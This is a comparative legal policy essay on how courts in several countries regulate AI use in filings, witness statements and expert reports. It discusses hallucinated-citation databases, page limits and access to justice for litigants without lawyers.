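The ruling treats a failure to check as serious fault, which the Florence judges had declined to do. It does not formally overrule them, since it applies a different code and concerns payments to the state rather than to an opponent. But lower courts usually give weight to the Court of Cassation's rulings. In August 2026, La Provincia Unica TV's *L'intelligenza artificiale in tribunale* (2026) reported, under a headline about gross negligence, that a judge in Lecco had censured a defence for citing nonexistent judgments.

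### Telling the client and telling the court

Italy's Article 13 requires lawyers to disclose AI use to their clients, while Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration to the judge and the other side. The judge and the other side can look up the citations, but a client usually can't tell a real judgment number from a false one.

The client can also use the information to forbid the firm to put her medical records into a public chatbot, to question a bill for twenty hours of drafting, or to ask who will read the judgments before the brief is filed. She has a financial reason to ask about AI use, because the appellant had to pay the Court of Cassation's €5,000 and the company had to pay the Sergipe fine. If her lawyer never told her about the AI, she may find it easier to recover such a sum from him.

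But the notice does not warn the court, because it is part of a confidential relationship and the judge and the opponent will not normally see it. Article 13 also does not require clients to tell their lawyers anything, so the English solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, who filed his client's AI research, would have learned nothing from it.

A lawyer who has explained AI tools to a client could easily repeat the explanation to the court on the first page of a brief. But lawyers have reasons to avoid both disclosures, since a notice to the client invites questions about the fee and a declaration to the court invites scrutiny from the opponent. Canada's Federal Court can count the few declarations it receives, but nobody can count the Italian notices because they stay in lawyers' own files. A missing notice is likely to come to light only when a client complains.

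## The same lawsuit under each set of rules

The rules are easiest to compare on a single set of facts. Suppose a small company sells jam under a registered trade mark and sues a market trader whose labels look much like its own. Four people in the case use AI:

- The company's lawyer drafts his written argument with an AI assistant. It cites twelve cases. He reads eleven, runs out of time and files. The twelfth, on how to calculate damages, does not exist.
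- A shop assistant, the company's witness, writes that two or three customers "seemed muddled" by the jars. She asks a chatbot to polish her English, and the statement she signs says that several customers "mistook" the trader's jam for the company's.
- The company's expert, a market researcher, has written comments on the labels from 1,200 shoppers. AI summarises them, and she bases her opinion on the summary.
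- The trader, who has no lawyer, files thirty pages of argument from a chatbot without reading them. Two of the cases in them do not exist.

A clerk finds the false cases. When the judge asks about them, the lawyer and the trader immediately tell the truth. This matters because courts have often punished evasive answers more heavily than the original mistakes.

### Who must say what

England appears twice in the table, first under its current rules and then under the Civil Justice Council's proposals, which the rule-makers may or may not adopt. The Northern Ireland row describes the direction that takes effect on 6 January 2027.

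| Court | Lawyer's argument | Shop assistant's statement | Researcher's report | Trader's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Must declare the passages AI wrote | Must declare AI if she pasted in its text | Should disclose AI in the summary of methodology | Must declare that AI wrote it |
| New South Wales | Must verify in the document that every reference exists, is accurate and is relevant | AI may not reword it, and she must state that it did not | Needed the court's permission first | Same duty as the lawyer |
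| Federal Court of Australia | No declaration unless asked, but he must have checked | Must reflect her own recollection; disclosure if the AI could affect how the court uses it | Must disclose the AI summary at the start | Same duty as the lawyer |
| England today | No declaration unless asked | No AI rule, but it should be in her own words | No AI rule in civil cases | No declaration unless asked |
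| England under the proposals | No declaration | Must declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance | Must declare the AI use in enough detail for others to test it | Guidance still to come |
| Northern Ireland | No declaration unless directed, but he must verify | Must make a declaration | Must make a declaration | Same duty as the lawyer |
| Singapore | No declaration unless asked, but he must check | AI may write a first draft but not strengthen her evidence | No declaration unless asked, but she must check | Same duty as the lawyer |
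| South Africa | No AI rule; he must not mislead the court | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| India | Must verify; a declaration is only in draft | No national AI rule in force | No national AI rule in force | No national AI rule in force |

The outcomes below are predictions, because none of these courts has a fixed scale of penalties and some have decided only a handful of cases.

| Court | Lawyer with one false case | Trader with two |
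|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Perhaps a small personal costs order, mainly if he did not declare the AI | Small costs order; the court may remove the argument from its file |
| New South Wales | Referral to the regulator, perhaps with costs | Costs order |
| Federal Court of Australia | Costs order or referral | Costs order |
| England, today or under the proposals | Referral to the regulator, perhaps with costs | Warning or costs order |
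| Northern Ireland | Costs order or referral | Costs order, or rejection of the document |
| Singapore | Personal costs order; two earlier cases led to S$800 and S$5,000 | Costs order, and the judge may disregard the argument |
| South Africa | Referral to the Legal Practice Council | Hard to predict, since the leading judgments concern lawyers |
| India | Costs order or referral to the bar's regulator | Costs order; one Bombay litigant had to pay 50,000 rupees |

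### The shop assistant's statement

The courts differ most over the witness. The New South Wales practice note forbids using a chatbot to rephrase her evidence, as happened here. It also requires her to state that no AI did so, and if she signs the standard sentence she will have said something untrue, perhaps without realising it. The note requires lawyers to tell experts about its requirements but does not require them to tell witnesses, although a sensible lawyer would. To fix this, she would need a new statement in her own words.

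She could not honestly sign the declaration proposed for England either. Whether shoppers confused the two jams is a central issue in the case, and "mistook" is a much stronger claim than "seemed muddled". If the chatbot had changed only her punctuation, she could sign in both places.

In Canada's Federal Court, the answer depends on how the words got into the document. If the witness pasted in the chatbot's version, her affidavit needs a declaration. The court exempts AI that only suggests changes for a person to consider and make by hand. If the chatbot had given her a list of suggestions and she had typed "mistook" herself, she would have nothing to declare, though the judge would read the same sentence. This distinction makes some sense for a lawyer's argument, where the person making the changes can judge whether they are right in law. It makes much less sense for testimony, because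 a witness can adopt a stronger word as easily by typing it as by pasting it.

The Federal Court of Australia's practice note would come closer to addressing the problem, because it requires disclosure of any AI use that might reasonably be expected to affect what the court does with the evidence. Changing "seemed muddled" to "mistook" surely qualifies, so the trader would know to ask her what she saw.

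Singapore's position is less clear. Its guide says that users cannot ask AI to strengthen evidence, but she may not have broken that rule, because she asked only for better English. She did fail to check that the result was accurate. In South Africa, India and England today, no rule would reveal that she used a chatbot. The trader, who has not read his own argument, would have to think to ask her about it.

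### The market researcher's summary

In New South Wales the researcher should have applied for permission before using AI. She would probably have to analyse the comments again without it or ask the court to excuse her. In Australia's Federal Court she may use AI freely but must disclose it, since the practice note covers summaries on which a witness bases an opinion. Canada's Federal Court exempts expert reports from its declaration because it expects the methodology section to disclose any AI use.

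Singapore's guide has no separate rules for experts. It forbids using AI to generate evidence, but a summary of genuine comments doesn't clearly count as that, so a researcher could reasonably think it was allowed. In South Africa, the other side may never learn about the summary unless it asks how the researcher reached her conclusions.

Disclosure is valuable here because it lets someone test the method. Another researcher could read 100 of the comments and check whether the AI sorted them sensibly. But the opponent in this lawsuit is a market trader, who is unlikely to hire another researcher. The judge could ask the report's own researcher to check a sample, but only if the report discloses that AI read the comments.

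### The twelfth case

All of these courts would hold the lawyer responsible for the invented case, but few have a rule that would have prompted him to check it before filing. In Canada he could declare that AI wrote paragraphs 14 to 22, as the notice requires, and still file the false citation in paragraph 19. In New South Wales he would have to state in his submissions that every citation exists, which might remind him that he had not looked at the twelfth one. England, South Africa and India have no equivalent step for an ordinary written argument, so catching the error would depend on his own habits.

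Singapore's older rule that lawyers must file a copy of every case they cite would help more than anything in its AI guide. Lawyers can still file an incomplete set, as the lawyer in *Tajudin* did, but anyone who compared the list with the copies there could see that some were missing.

India differs from the rest because the company could win there and then have to argue the lawsuit again. If the judge relies on the twelfth case, the judgment counts as no decision at all under *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. An Indian client therefore has more reason than most to ask whether anyone has read the cited cases.

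The trader has broken a rule almost everywhere, though he may not have heard of it. In England, a judge who suspects he used a chatbot may ask him what he checked. According to New Law Journal, the judges' guidance acknowledges that chatbots may be the only help litigants like him receive. Singapore's courts answer the question *Can I use generative AI like ChatGPT to prepare my court documents for me?* on a government website, but he would have to look for it.

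### Disclosure requirements

The main argument for disclosure is that it shows readers which parts of a filing to check. If the lawyer had declared paragraphs 14 to 22, the clerk could have started with the cases cited there. Canada's Federal Court gives this reason for its declaration, which notifies the judge and the parties "so that they can govern themselves accordingly".

Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no cogent reason for a declaration where a person has properly verified the content. Someone reading a filing can't tell whether a person verified it, but that is a better reason to ask about the checks than to ask about AI. A clerk would learn more from "I have read all twelve cases" than from "AI wrote paragraphs 14 to 22".

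Stigma is another objection. The Canadian court can promise not to hold a declaration against anyone, but it cannot stop an opponent from treating the declared paragraphs as the weak part of the argument. The court would not want to stop this, because the point of a declaration is to prompt extra scrutiny. Hardly any lawyers make the declaration, which suggests they are aware of this risk.

Even if everybody complied, disclosure would become less useful as more people used AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of AI-assisted filings contain a false citation and hardly any others do. If 20 filings in 100 use AI and all 20 are declared, a clerk who checks those 20 will find about four bad ones and can skip the other 80. If 95 filings use AI, the clerk has 95 to check, and the declarations have saved almost no work. Disclosure is even less useful when compliance is poor. If only one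 of the original 20 is declared, most of the false citations will be in filings that appear not to need checking.

Disclosure is more useful when it describes what AI did. The trader learns very little from "AI was used", especially once everyone writes it. "AI sorted 1,200 comments into four groups, and I read 50 of them to check" would be useful even if every expert in the country worked that way, because the other side could test it. Disclosure therefore suits the researcher's report much better than the lawyer's argument.

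What triggers the duty to declare can also be unclear. Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* reported an expert's view that precision was needed. Under the Canadian notice, for example, if the lawyer had found the twelfth case with AI research software and written the paragraph himself, he could conclude in good faith that he had nothing to declare.

Singapore's courts ask about AI use only when something looks wrong. That avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't help a clerk who is still looking for the false case.

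### Certification requirements

A certificate deals directly with the harm, because the company's lawyer was wrong to cite a case he had not opened, not to use an AI assistant. If he had to certify his citations, he would need to read the twelfth case, remove it, or sign without grounds. If the certificate applies to every filing, as Ontario's does, nobody has to decide what counts as AI. New South Wales requires verification only where the author used generative AI, so its rule keeps some of the uncertainty of disclosure rules.

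Careless people will sign a certificate too, which is the usual objection to requiring one. Ontario's lawyers have filed documents citing invented cases since its certificate became compulsory. If the certificate is a standard sentence in a firm's template, lawyers may soon give it little thought.

The effect of a certificate depends on its wording. A lawyer who has read eleven of the twelve cases he cites might sincerely sign that he is "satisfied" all of them are authentic, but he could not sincerely sign "I have opened and read every case cited above". The specific wording reminds him of the step he skipped and makes a false signature harder to excuse as an oversight. In England, where contempt depends on what the lawyer knew, he would at least have known that he had not read the case.

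Courts could also require proof that is hard to supply from a template. They could ask for copies of the cited judgments, as in Singapore, or for links, which would be cheaper. Either would have exposed the twelfth case. But nobody would catch a misquotation from a real case without reading the passage, and copying dozens of judgments for a small claim would waste money.

A certificate largely repeats duties that lawyers already have, but the company's lawyer filed despite those duties, and having to sign might have stopped him. The certificate would matter more to the trader, who may first learn of the duty from the form. A certificate of this kind does not help with the shop assistant's statement, because her memory cannot be checked against a database.

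### Prohibitions

The case for prohibiting AI is strongest for witness statements. The clerk can look up a judgment, but once AI has changed "seemed muddled" to "mistook", only the shop assistant can say what she originally meant, and by then she may remember it the new way. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), a critic of the English proposal, still agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and that AI should only do basic jobs such as correcting spelling, according to Legal Futures.

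APIL objected to the declaration that would enforce this, warning of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes that increase costs and delay. Here, the trader could learn about the chatbot and ask the judge to exclude the statement, and both sides could spend a morning arguing about where one verb came from. The Council's working group had similar doubts. Local Government Lawyer reported that after the consultation closed, the group was still considering whether any disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" justice.

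A judge can keep such disputes short by treating the use of a chatbot like any other reason to doubt a witness. She can let the trader ask about it and give the statement less weight if the answers are poor. Without a declaration, the same argument could still arise mid-trial, when it is harder to deal with.

Enforcement is the more serious problem, because ordinary word processors now offer to improve sentences. If the shop assistant's word processor suggested changing "seemed muddled by" to "were confused by" and she accepted, AI would have reworded her evidence even though she never opened a chatbot. In New South Wales she would then sign a false statement about her use of AI, and a cross-examiner who discovered this could make her look like a liar even though she was honest.

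Exceptions help only if rule-makers foresee the need for them. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that the Council's interim definition excluded accessibility software. This exclusion could protect, for example, a witness with a speech impairment who uses a program to help her write. The New South Wales note's list of exclusions does not include accessibility software.

Still, a rule can be worth having even if courts rarely catch anyone breaking it. Lawyers prepare most witness statements in commercial cases, and a lawyer who knows the court forbids AI rewording has a strong reason not to risk his career for smoother prose. A clear ban is also easy to explain to a shop assistant, who has to write the statement without help and ignore the software's suggestions. Witnesses would be safer under a ban if they also had to keep their first draft, because a judge could then compare it with the final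 statement and see whether the software had changed anything that mattered.

Banning experts from using AI without permission is harder to justify. The researcher would need 20 hours to read 1,200 comments at a minute each, at the company's expense, and by the end she might well be less consistent than the software. The New South Wales rule does have a benefit, because the expert must explain the method in advance and normally attach her prompts to the report. But a court could require the same record without making her apply for permission. The application adds only the chance to reject a bad method before the client has paid for it, and a judge at an early hearing will often have little basis for assessing the method without any results.

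## Fabricated citations since the rules began, and litigants without lawyers

Courts wrote most of these rules to stop false citations, but nobody knows whether they have become rarer since. Several people count the cases in which a court noticed a false citation, and their totals have risen steeply in countries with and without rules. The counts are better evidence of who files false citations. In each of the four countries with a breakdown, most of the people who filed them had no lawyer.

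### Charlotin's international database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, began the best-known count of cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 because he could find little data on them in legal work. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had recorded 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

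Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the judge did more than mention AI briefly and found, or at least suggested, that a filing contained hallucinated material. It makes an exception for some judgments whose judges have been accused, without proof, of using AI. A court's guess that a litigant used AI can be enough. In one of the oldest entries, from Western Australia in May 2023, a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities, and the court said only that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. If a judge ignores an invented case without mentioning AI, the decision is not included. Many entries record only a warning, with no penalty.

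According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the database held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. The other 692 came from all other countries combined. *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (Mach, 2026) reported that Canada had more than 150 by late May. Soon after the launch, Law360 Canada found 123 American entries, 17 Australian, 13 Canadian and 9 British. The ranking partly reflects how easy it is to search each country's court records. Charlotin says his American coverage is strong because information about American cases is more accessible.

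New cases appear to have become less frequent in 2026. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doubts that hallucinations are a major problem. His opinion carries some weight because he has built an automatic citation checker and would benefit if people were more alarmed.

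But part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the November total for earlier years. If Charlotin sorts cases by the date of the decision, he has added about 230 older ones since December, an increase of a third. A similar correction would raise the third quarter of 2026 from 376 to about 500. The first quarter would probably rise less, because he has had longer to find its cases. It will take several more months to tell whether the fall is real.

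Better tools could also reduce the count without making filings much more accurate, because judges and opponents are less likely to notice a misdescribed real case than an invented one.

### Lee's tracker of UK cases

In February 2025 the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases involving AI hallucinations. Early in 2026 he described the thirty-eighth in Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations*. His tracker reached 76 entries on 3 September and 100 on 28 October. Lee writes that he had expected the technology to improve enough by now that hallucinations would no longer be a significant problem, and that he was wrong.

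| Court or tribunal | Share of Lee's 100 entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24% |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21% |
| High Court | 17% |
| Upper Tribunal | 16% |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7% |
| County Court | 5% |
| Family Court | 3% |
| Sheriff Appeal Court, in Scotland | 2% |
| Five other courts and tribunals | 1% each |

Lee provisionally places 64% of the entries in a category for litigants in person, which also includes lawyers who represented themselves and companies without a lawyer. He places 18% in a category for lawyers and their firms. The other 18% are mixed or unclear, for example because an adviser prepared a document for someone who otherwise had no help. He warns that some cases are disputed or only suspected, that an entry is not always a separate judgment, and that the percentages do not show which group makes more mistakes.

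Lee added 62 entries for the whole UK between early 2026 and late October, far more than the 25 or so cases that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in England and Wales. Some of his entries may concern older decisions, and the Bureau counted other problems besides false citations. In one such case, Bot Mutiny reports, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would win the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

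### Why the counts cannot measure a rule's effect

A false citation enters a database only if somebody uses AI, it produces an error, the user misses the error, an opponent or judge catches it, the judge writes about it, the court publishes the decision, and a researcher finds the decision. A rule on AI mainly affects whether the user catches the error, while the remaining steps have been changing for other reasons.

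Here is an example with invented figures. A court receives 10,000 filings a year. In the first year, people use AI for 10% of them, 5% of those contain a false citation, and somebody notices a fifth of the false ones, so the database gains 10 cases. The court then adopts a rule that halves the error rate to 2.5%. Meanwhile, AI use rises to 30% of filings, and judges, who now know what to look for, notice two-fifths of the false ones, so the database gains 30 cases. The number of cases recorded in a year has tripled even though the rule halved the error rate.

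Recorded cases could also fall without any improvement if judges tire of writing about false citations and ignore them.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 in which the court flagged non-existent cases. The court found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of them and did not establish the source in the other 29. Some of those 29 may be ordinary mistakes that nobody would have recorded before chatbots existed.

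The number of non-existent cases cited is even harder to establish. Macintosh Zheng counted 211, but the court did not name them in 54 of the decisions. Judges may have a good reason to omit the names. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, quotes a tribunal judge who did so because an AI model might collect them from the published decision and cite them again.

The counts also omit every filing without an error. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database are a tiny fraction of American litigation, but the same is true of any count of detected misconduct. A court that wants an error rate has to examine filings that nobody has complained about.

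### Comparing places with and without rules

Canada has more courts with disclosure or certification rules than the UK, and it also has more recorded cases. Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 138 decisions by 13 April 2026, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), with seven from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 51 from the first months of 2026. Lee's tracker of UK cases did not reach 100 until six months later, although the UK has many more people. Canadian courts and tribunals may publish more of their decisions, or Canadian judges may mention false citations more readily, so the difference does not show that Canada's rules make things worse.

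The magazine argues that none of the institutional responses has slowed the growth in false citations. The figures show only that the responses have not stopped it, since we can't tell from them how many false citations there would have been without any rules. Most Canadian courts and tribunals still had no AI policy in July 2026, so much of the growth may have come from places without rules. The Federal Court requires a declaration, but hardly anyone makes one, so its record provides little evidence of what declarations would achieve if people made them.

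Australia is in principle a better place to compare rules, because neighbouring states have chosen opposite ones. But New South Wales's most distinctive rules are about evidence, and a database of invented cases cannot show whether fewer witnesses now use chatbots to reword their statements.

Researchers could usefully take random samples of filings from before and after a rule began, look up every citation in them, and do the same in a similar court without the rule. They would record who wrote each filing and whether that person had a lawyer. The samples would have to be large. If 2% of filings contained a false citation and the rule halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. Software could look up the citations first, so people would only need to check the ones it failed to find.

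Courts could help at little cost by publishing the number of filings they receive from people with and without lawyers. They could also ask people, when they file, to say anonymously whether they used AI. People would risk no extra scrutiny by answering, so they would probably be more honest than in a declaration on the first page.

Some rule changes suit this kind of study. England's Upper Tribunal added its certificate to the judicial review form first, so a researcher could compare those claims with appeals whose forms had not yet changed. Northern Ireland's direction takes effect on 6 January 2027, so a researcher would need filings from 2026 as a baseline.

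### Who files the false citations

| Country and source | Entries | People without lawyers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Vaquill AI's count from Charlotin's data (October 2026) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom, Lee (October 2026) | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Australia, UNSW centre (2025) | 87 | 78% | 11% |
| Canada, National Magazine (April 2026) | 138 | 82% | At most 18% |

The compilers define their categories differently, so small gaps between the countries mean little. The majority of people without lawyers in every row is harder to dismiss, but it does not prove that they are more careless with AI. They may use it more often, and they are far more common in some courts than in others. In British employment tribunals, one case in three had a litigant in person in 2023, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*.

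Judgments may also be less likely to mention lawyers' false citations. A law firm that learns of one knows how to withdraw it quickly, and the other side may accept an apology and a payment. A litigant in person may insist that the case exists because the chatbot has confirmed it, so the judge has to address it in the decision.

### What courts do without professional discipline

Professional discipline works partly by threatening a lawyer's livelihood. A solicitor who reads that a tribunal has struck somebody off for filing unchecked AI text has a reason to change her habits, because she will file hundreds more documents. A litigant in person has no licence to lose, may go to court only once in his life, and is unlikely to have read about others who made the same mistake. Penalties can still compensate the other side, but they do little to warn other litigants in person.

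Courts have mostly responded mildly. Charlotin records six Canadian decisions dated between 20 and 28 May 2026, all involving litigants without lawyers. He lists no consequence in three and only a warning in a fourth. In the other two, the Federal Court ordered one litigant to pay C$100 and removed another's memorandum from the court record. Charlotin reports that in the Alberta case *NCR v KKB* (July 2025), the judge disregarded the fabricated citations and made no costs order against the litigant who filed them.

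Judges have sometimes gone much further. A Quebec court, for example, ordered a man to pay C$5,000. A large order may be fair to an opponent who has paid a lawyer to search for cases that do not exist. But the opponent gets nothing if the litigant cannot pay, and the order may deter people with good claims. Refusing the document is often better because it removes the false law without bankrupting the litigant. It is harsh only if the document also contained a good point that the litigant has no other chance to make.

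A federal court in Missouri took a more specific approach, ordering a litigant to attach a certification to every future filing. This adds no expense and applies only to someone who has already shown that she needs it, but it comes after the first false citation.

Plain-language guidance is meant to work earlier. Ireland's Labour Court tells parties that they may use AI but remain responsible for its accuracy. South Australia's Supreme Court prepared an information sheet to go with its AI guidelines, which the state's employment tribunal adopted in June 2026 (South Australian Employment Tribunal, *SAET adopts Supreme Court Gen AI guidelines*, 2026). The Civil Justice Council wants urgent guidance for litigants in person, and Keers has made a similar complaint about Northern Ireland. Many litigants will never open the court's website, though, so a form they have to sign is more likely to reach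 them.

Macintosh Zheng doubts that even a signed form would help, because someone who does not know that AI invents cases will certify in good faith that they are authentic. He is right about a form on which litigants state only that they believe the cases are real. But if they had to provide a link to each judgment, they would have to try to find every case, including any invented ones. Zheng has an interest here, since he is building a citation checker, but his argument does not depend on it.

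National Magazine proposes turning to the companies that make the chatbots. It points out that courts have punished lawyers and litigants without, as far as anyone can tell, questioning the developers, whose main response has been a one-line warning that AI can make mistakes. The argument has some force, because a developer can fix an error for millions of users at once, and if Charlotin is right about why cases are falling, better models have done more than any practice direction. But a judge hearing a dispute between a tenant and a landlord has no power over a software company that is not a party to it. Somebody would have to sue the company or persuade a legislature to act.

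### The 300-page skeleton argument

AI also causes problems other than false citations when people represent themselves. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* (2026), a claimant appealed to Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal after an employment tribunal struck out his claim. He used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, according to Employment Cases Update's *Practice and procedure*. Lee's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* also discusses the case.

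A skeleton argument is supposed to be an outline. This one is 300 pages long, and at two minutes a page, the judge and the other side's lawyers would each need ten hours to read it. It would take as long to read even if every citation were correct, and rules about verification would not address that. Before chatbots, writing 300 pages took weeks, which kept most people from doing it.

In another case, a litigant known as CX asked a tribunal to reconsider a ruling on remedy and sent it four documents totalling 47 pages. The Law Gazette reports that the judge thought AI had written them and found them repetitive and sometimes hard to understand. She said CX's points would be easier to follow in a single document written in CX's own words.

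One answer to long AI-written filings is a page limit. It applies to everybody, so the judge need not work out whether AI wrote the document, and a clerk can enforce it without reading the argument. Litigants can use the same software that produced 300 pages to shorten them. But litigants in person often do not know which of their points matter, and in cutting 300 pages to 20, they or the chatbot may remove the one argument that would have won. Tribunals could reduce that risk by asking litigants for a one-page list of the mistakes they say the lower tribunal made, and by letting them apply for more space. A word limit would be better, because people can evade a page limit with small type.

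The employment tribunals have already tightened their procedure for interim relief. An employee who says she was dismissed for whistleblowing can apply for this urgent order, which may keep her on full pay until the main hearing. Applications have risen sharply, and 42BR's *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* reports that the presidents of the tribunals in England and Wales and in Scotland noted that they often show signs of AI use. The presidents' joint guidance, which took effect on 22 June 2026, reminds judges that the remedy is exceptional (Dino, 2026, *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*) and sets stricter procedural requirements and time limits (Kelly). These measures are easy to administer because they apply whether or not the applicant used AI, but they therefore also bind whistleblowers with strong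 cases who did not use it.

### Access to justice and the cost to everyone else

Many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer, and employment tribunal claimants get no legal aid. Their realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. NSRLP's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025), from a Canadian project that supports litigants without lawyers, describes AI as an apparent chance to level the playing field, especially against an opponent who has a lawyer. The Law Gazette reports that two of England's most senior judges, the Master of the Rolls and the Lady Chief Justice, have praised AI for helping litigants in person to formulate their claims.

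A chatbot can explain what a limitation period is, put events in order and turn an angry letter into a list of complaints that a judge can answer, all without citing a case. It is riskier when the chatbot supplies the law, because litigants in person are the users least able to spot its errors.

AI can also encourage people to bring claims that they don't understand. The Law Gazette describes a woman who said her employer had dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. She had apparently used ChatGPT for her statement and submissions, which were long but mostly relevant. At the hearing, her arguments were vague, and the judge had a strong feeling that she did not understand her claim. A lawyer might have told her at the start whether it was worth bringing. She was perhaps no worse off than someone with no advice, though, since people brought weak claims without AI too.

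Opponents bear much of the cost. McIlveen, in *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, describes AI-drafted claims that read well but have little substance and make many allegations without assessing any of them. She advises employers' solicitors to check every authority and to warn claimants that unreasonable conduct may lead to a costs order. Answering a long, hopeless claim is an annoyance for a large company, but the bill may lead a café owner with four employees to settle.

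Strict rules can also hurt the people who most need help. Sookman (2026) asked in a speech in June whether courts and regulators have thought enough about how AI rules affect individual litigants. One of his examples is an injured worker in Ontario whose paralegal cited non-existent cases. The tribunal refused to rely on them and dismissed the worker's appeal, although it may well have reached the same result without the false cases.

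We know even less about how often AI helps litigants without lawyers than about how often it misleads them. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) begins its observations on the subject with how little is known. The trackers record a litigant whose chatbot invented a case, but they would leave out a tenant who used one to write a clear two-page defence and kept her home. A judge who reads mostly about invented cases could easily conclude that people without lawyers should not use AI, but a ban would fall hardest on those with no other help.

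Litigants in person can comply with most of the measures that save opponents and courts the most time. A person without legal training can paste a link to each judgment or keep to a word limit, and can usually explain in her own words what happened to her. But she cannot reliably judge whether a real case supports her argument. If a court requires her to certify that it does, she will either sign without knowing or leave out a case that might have helped her.
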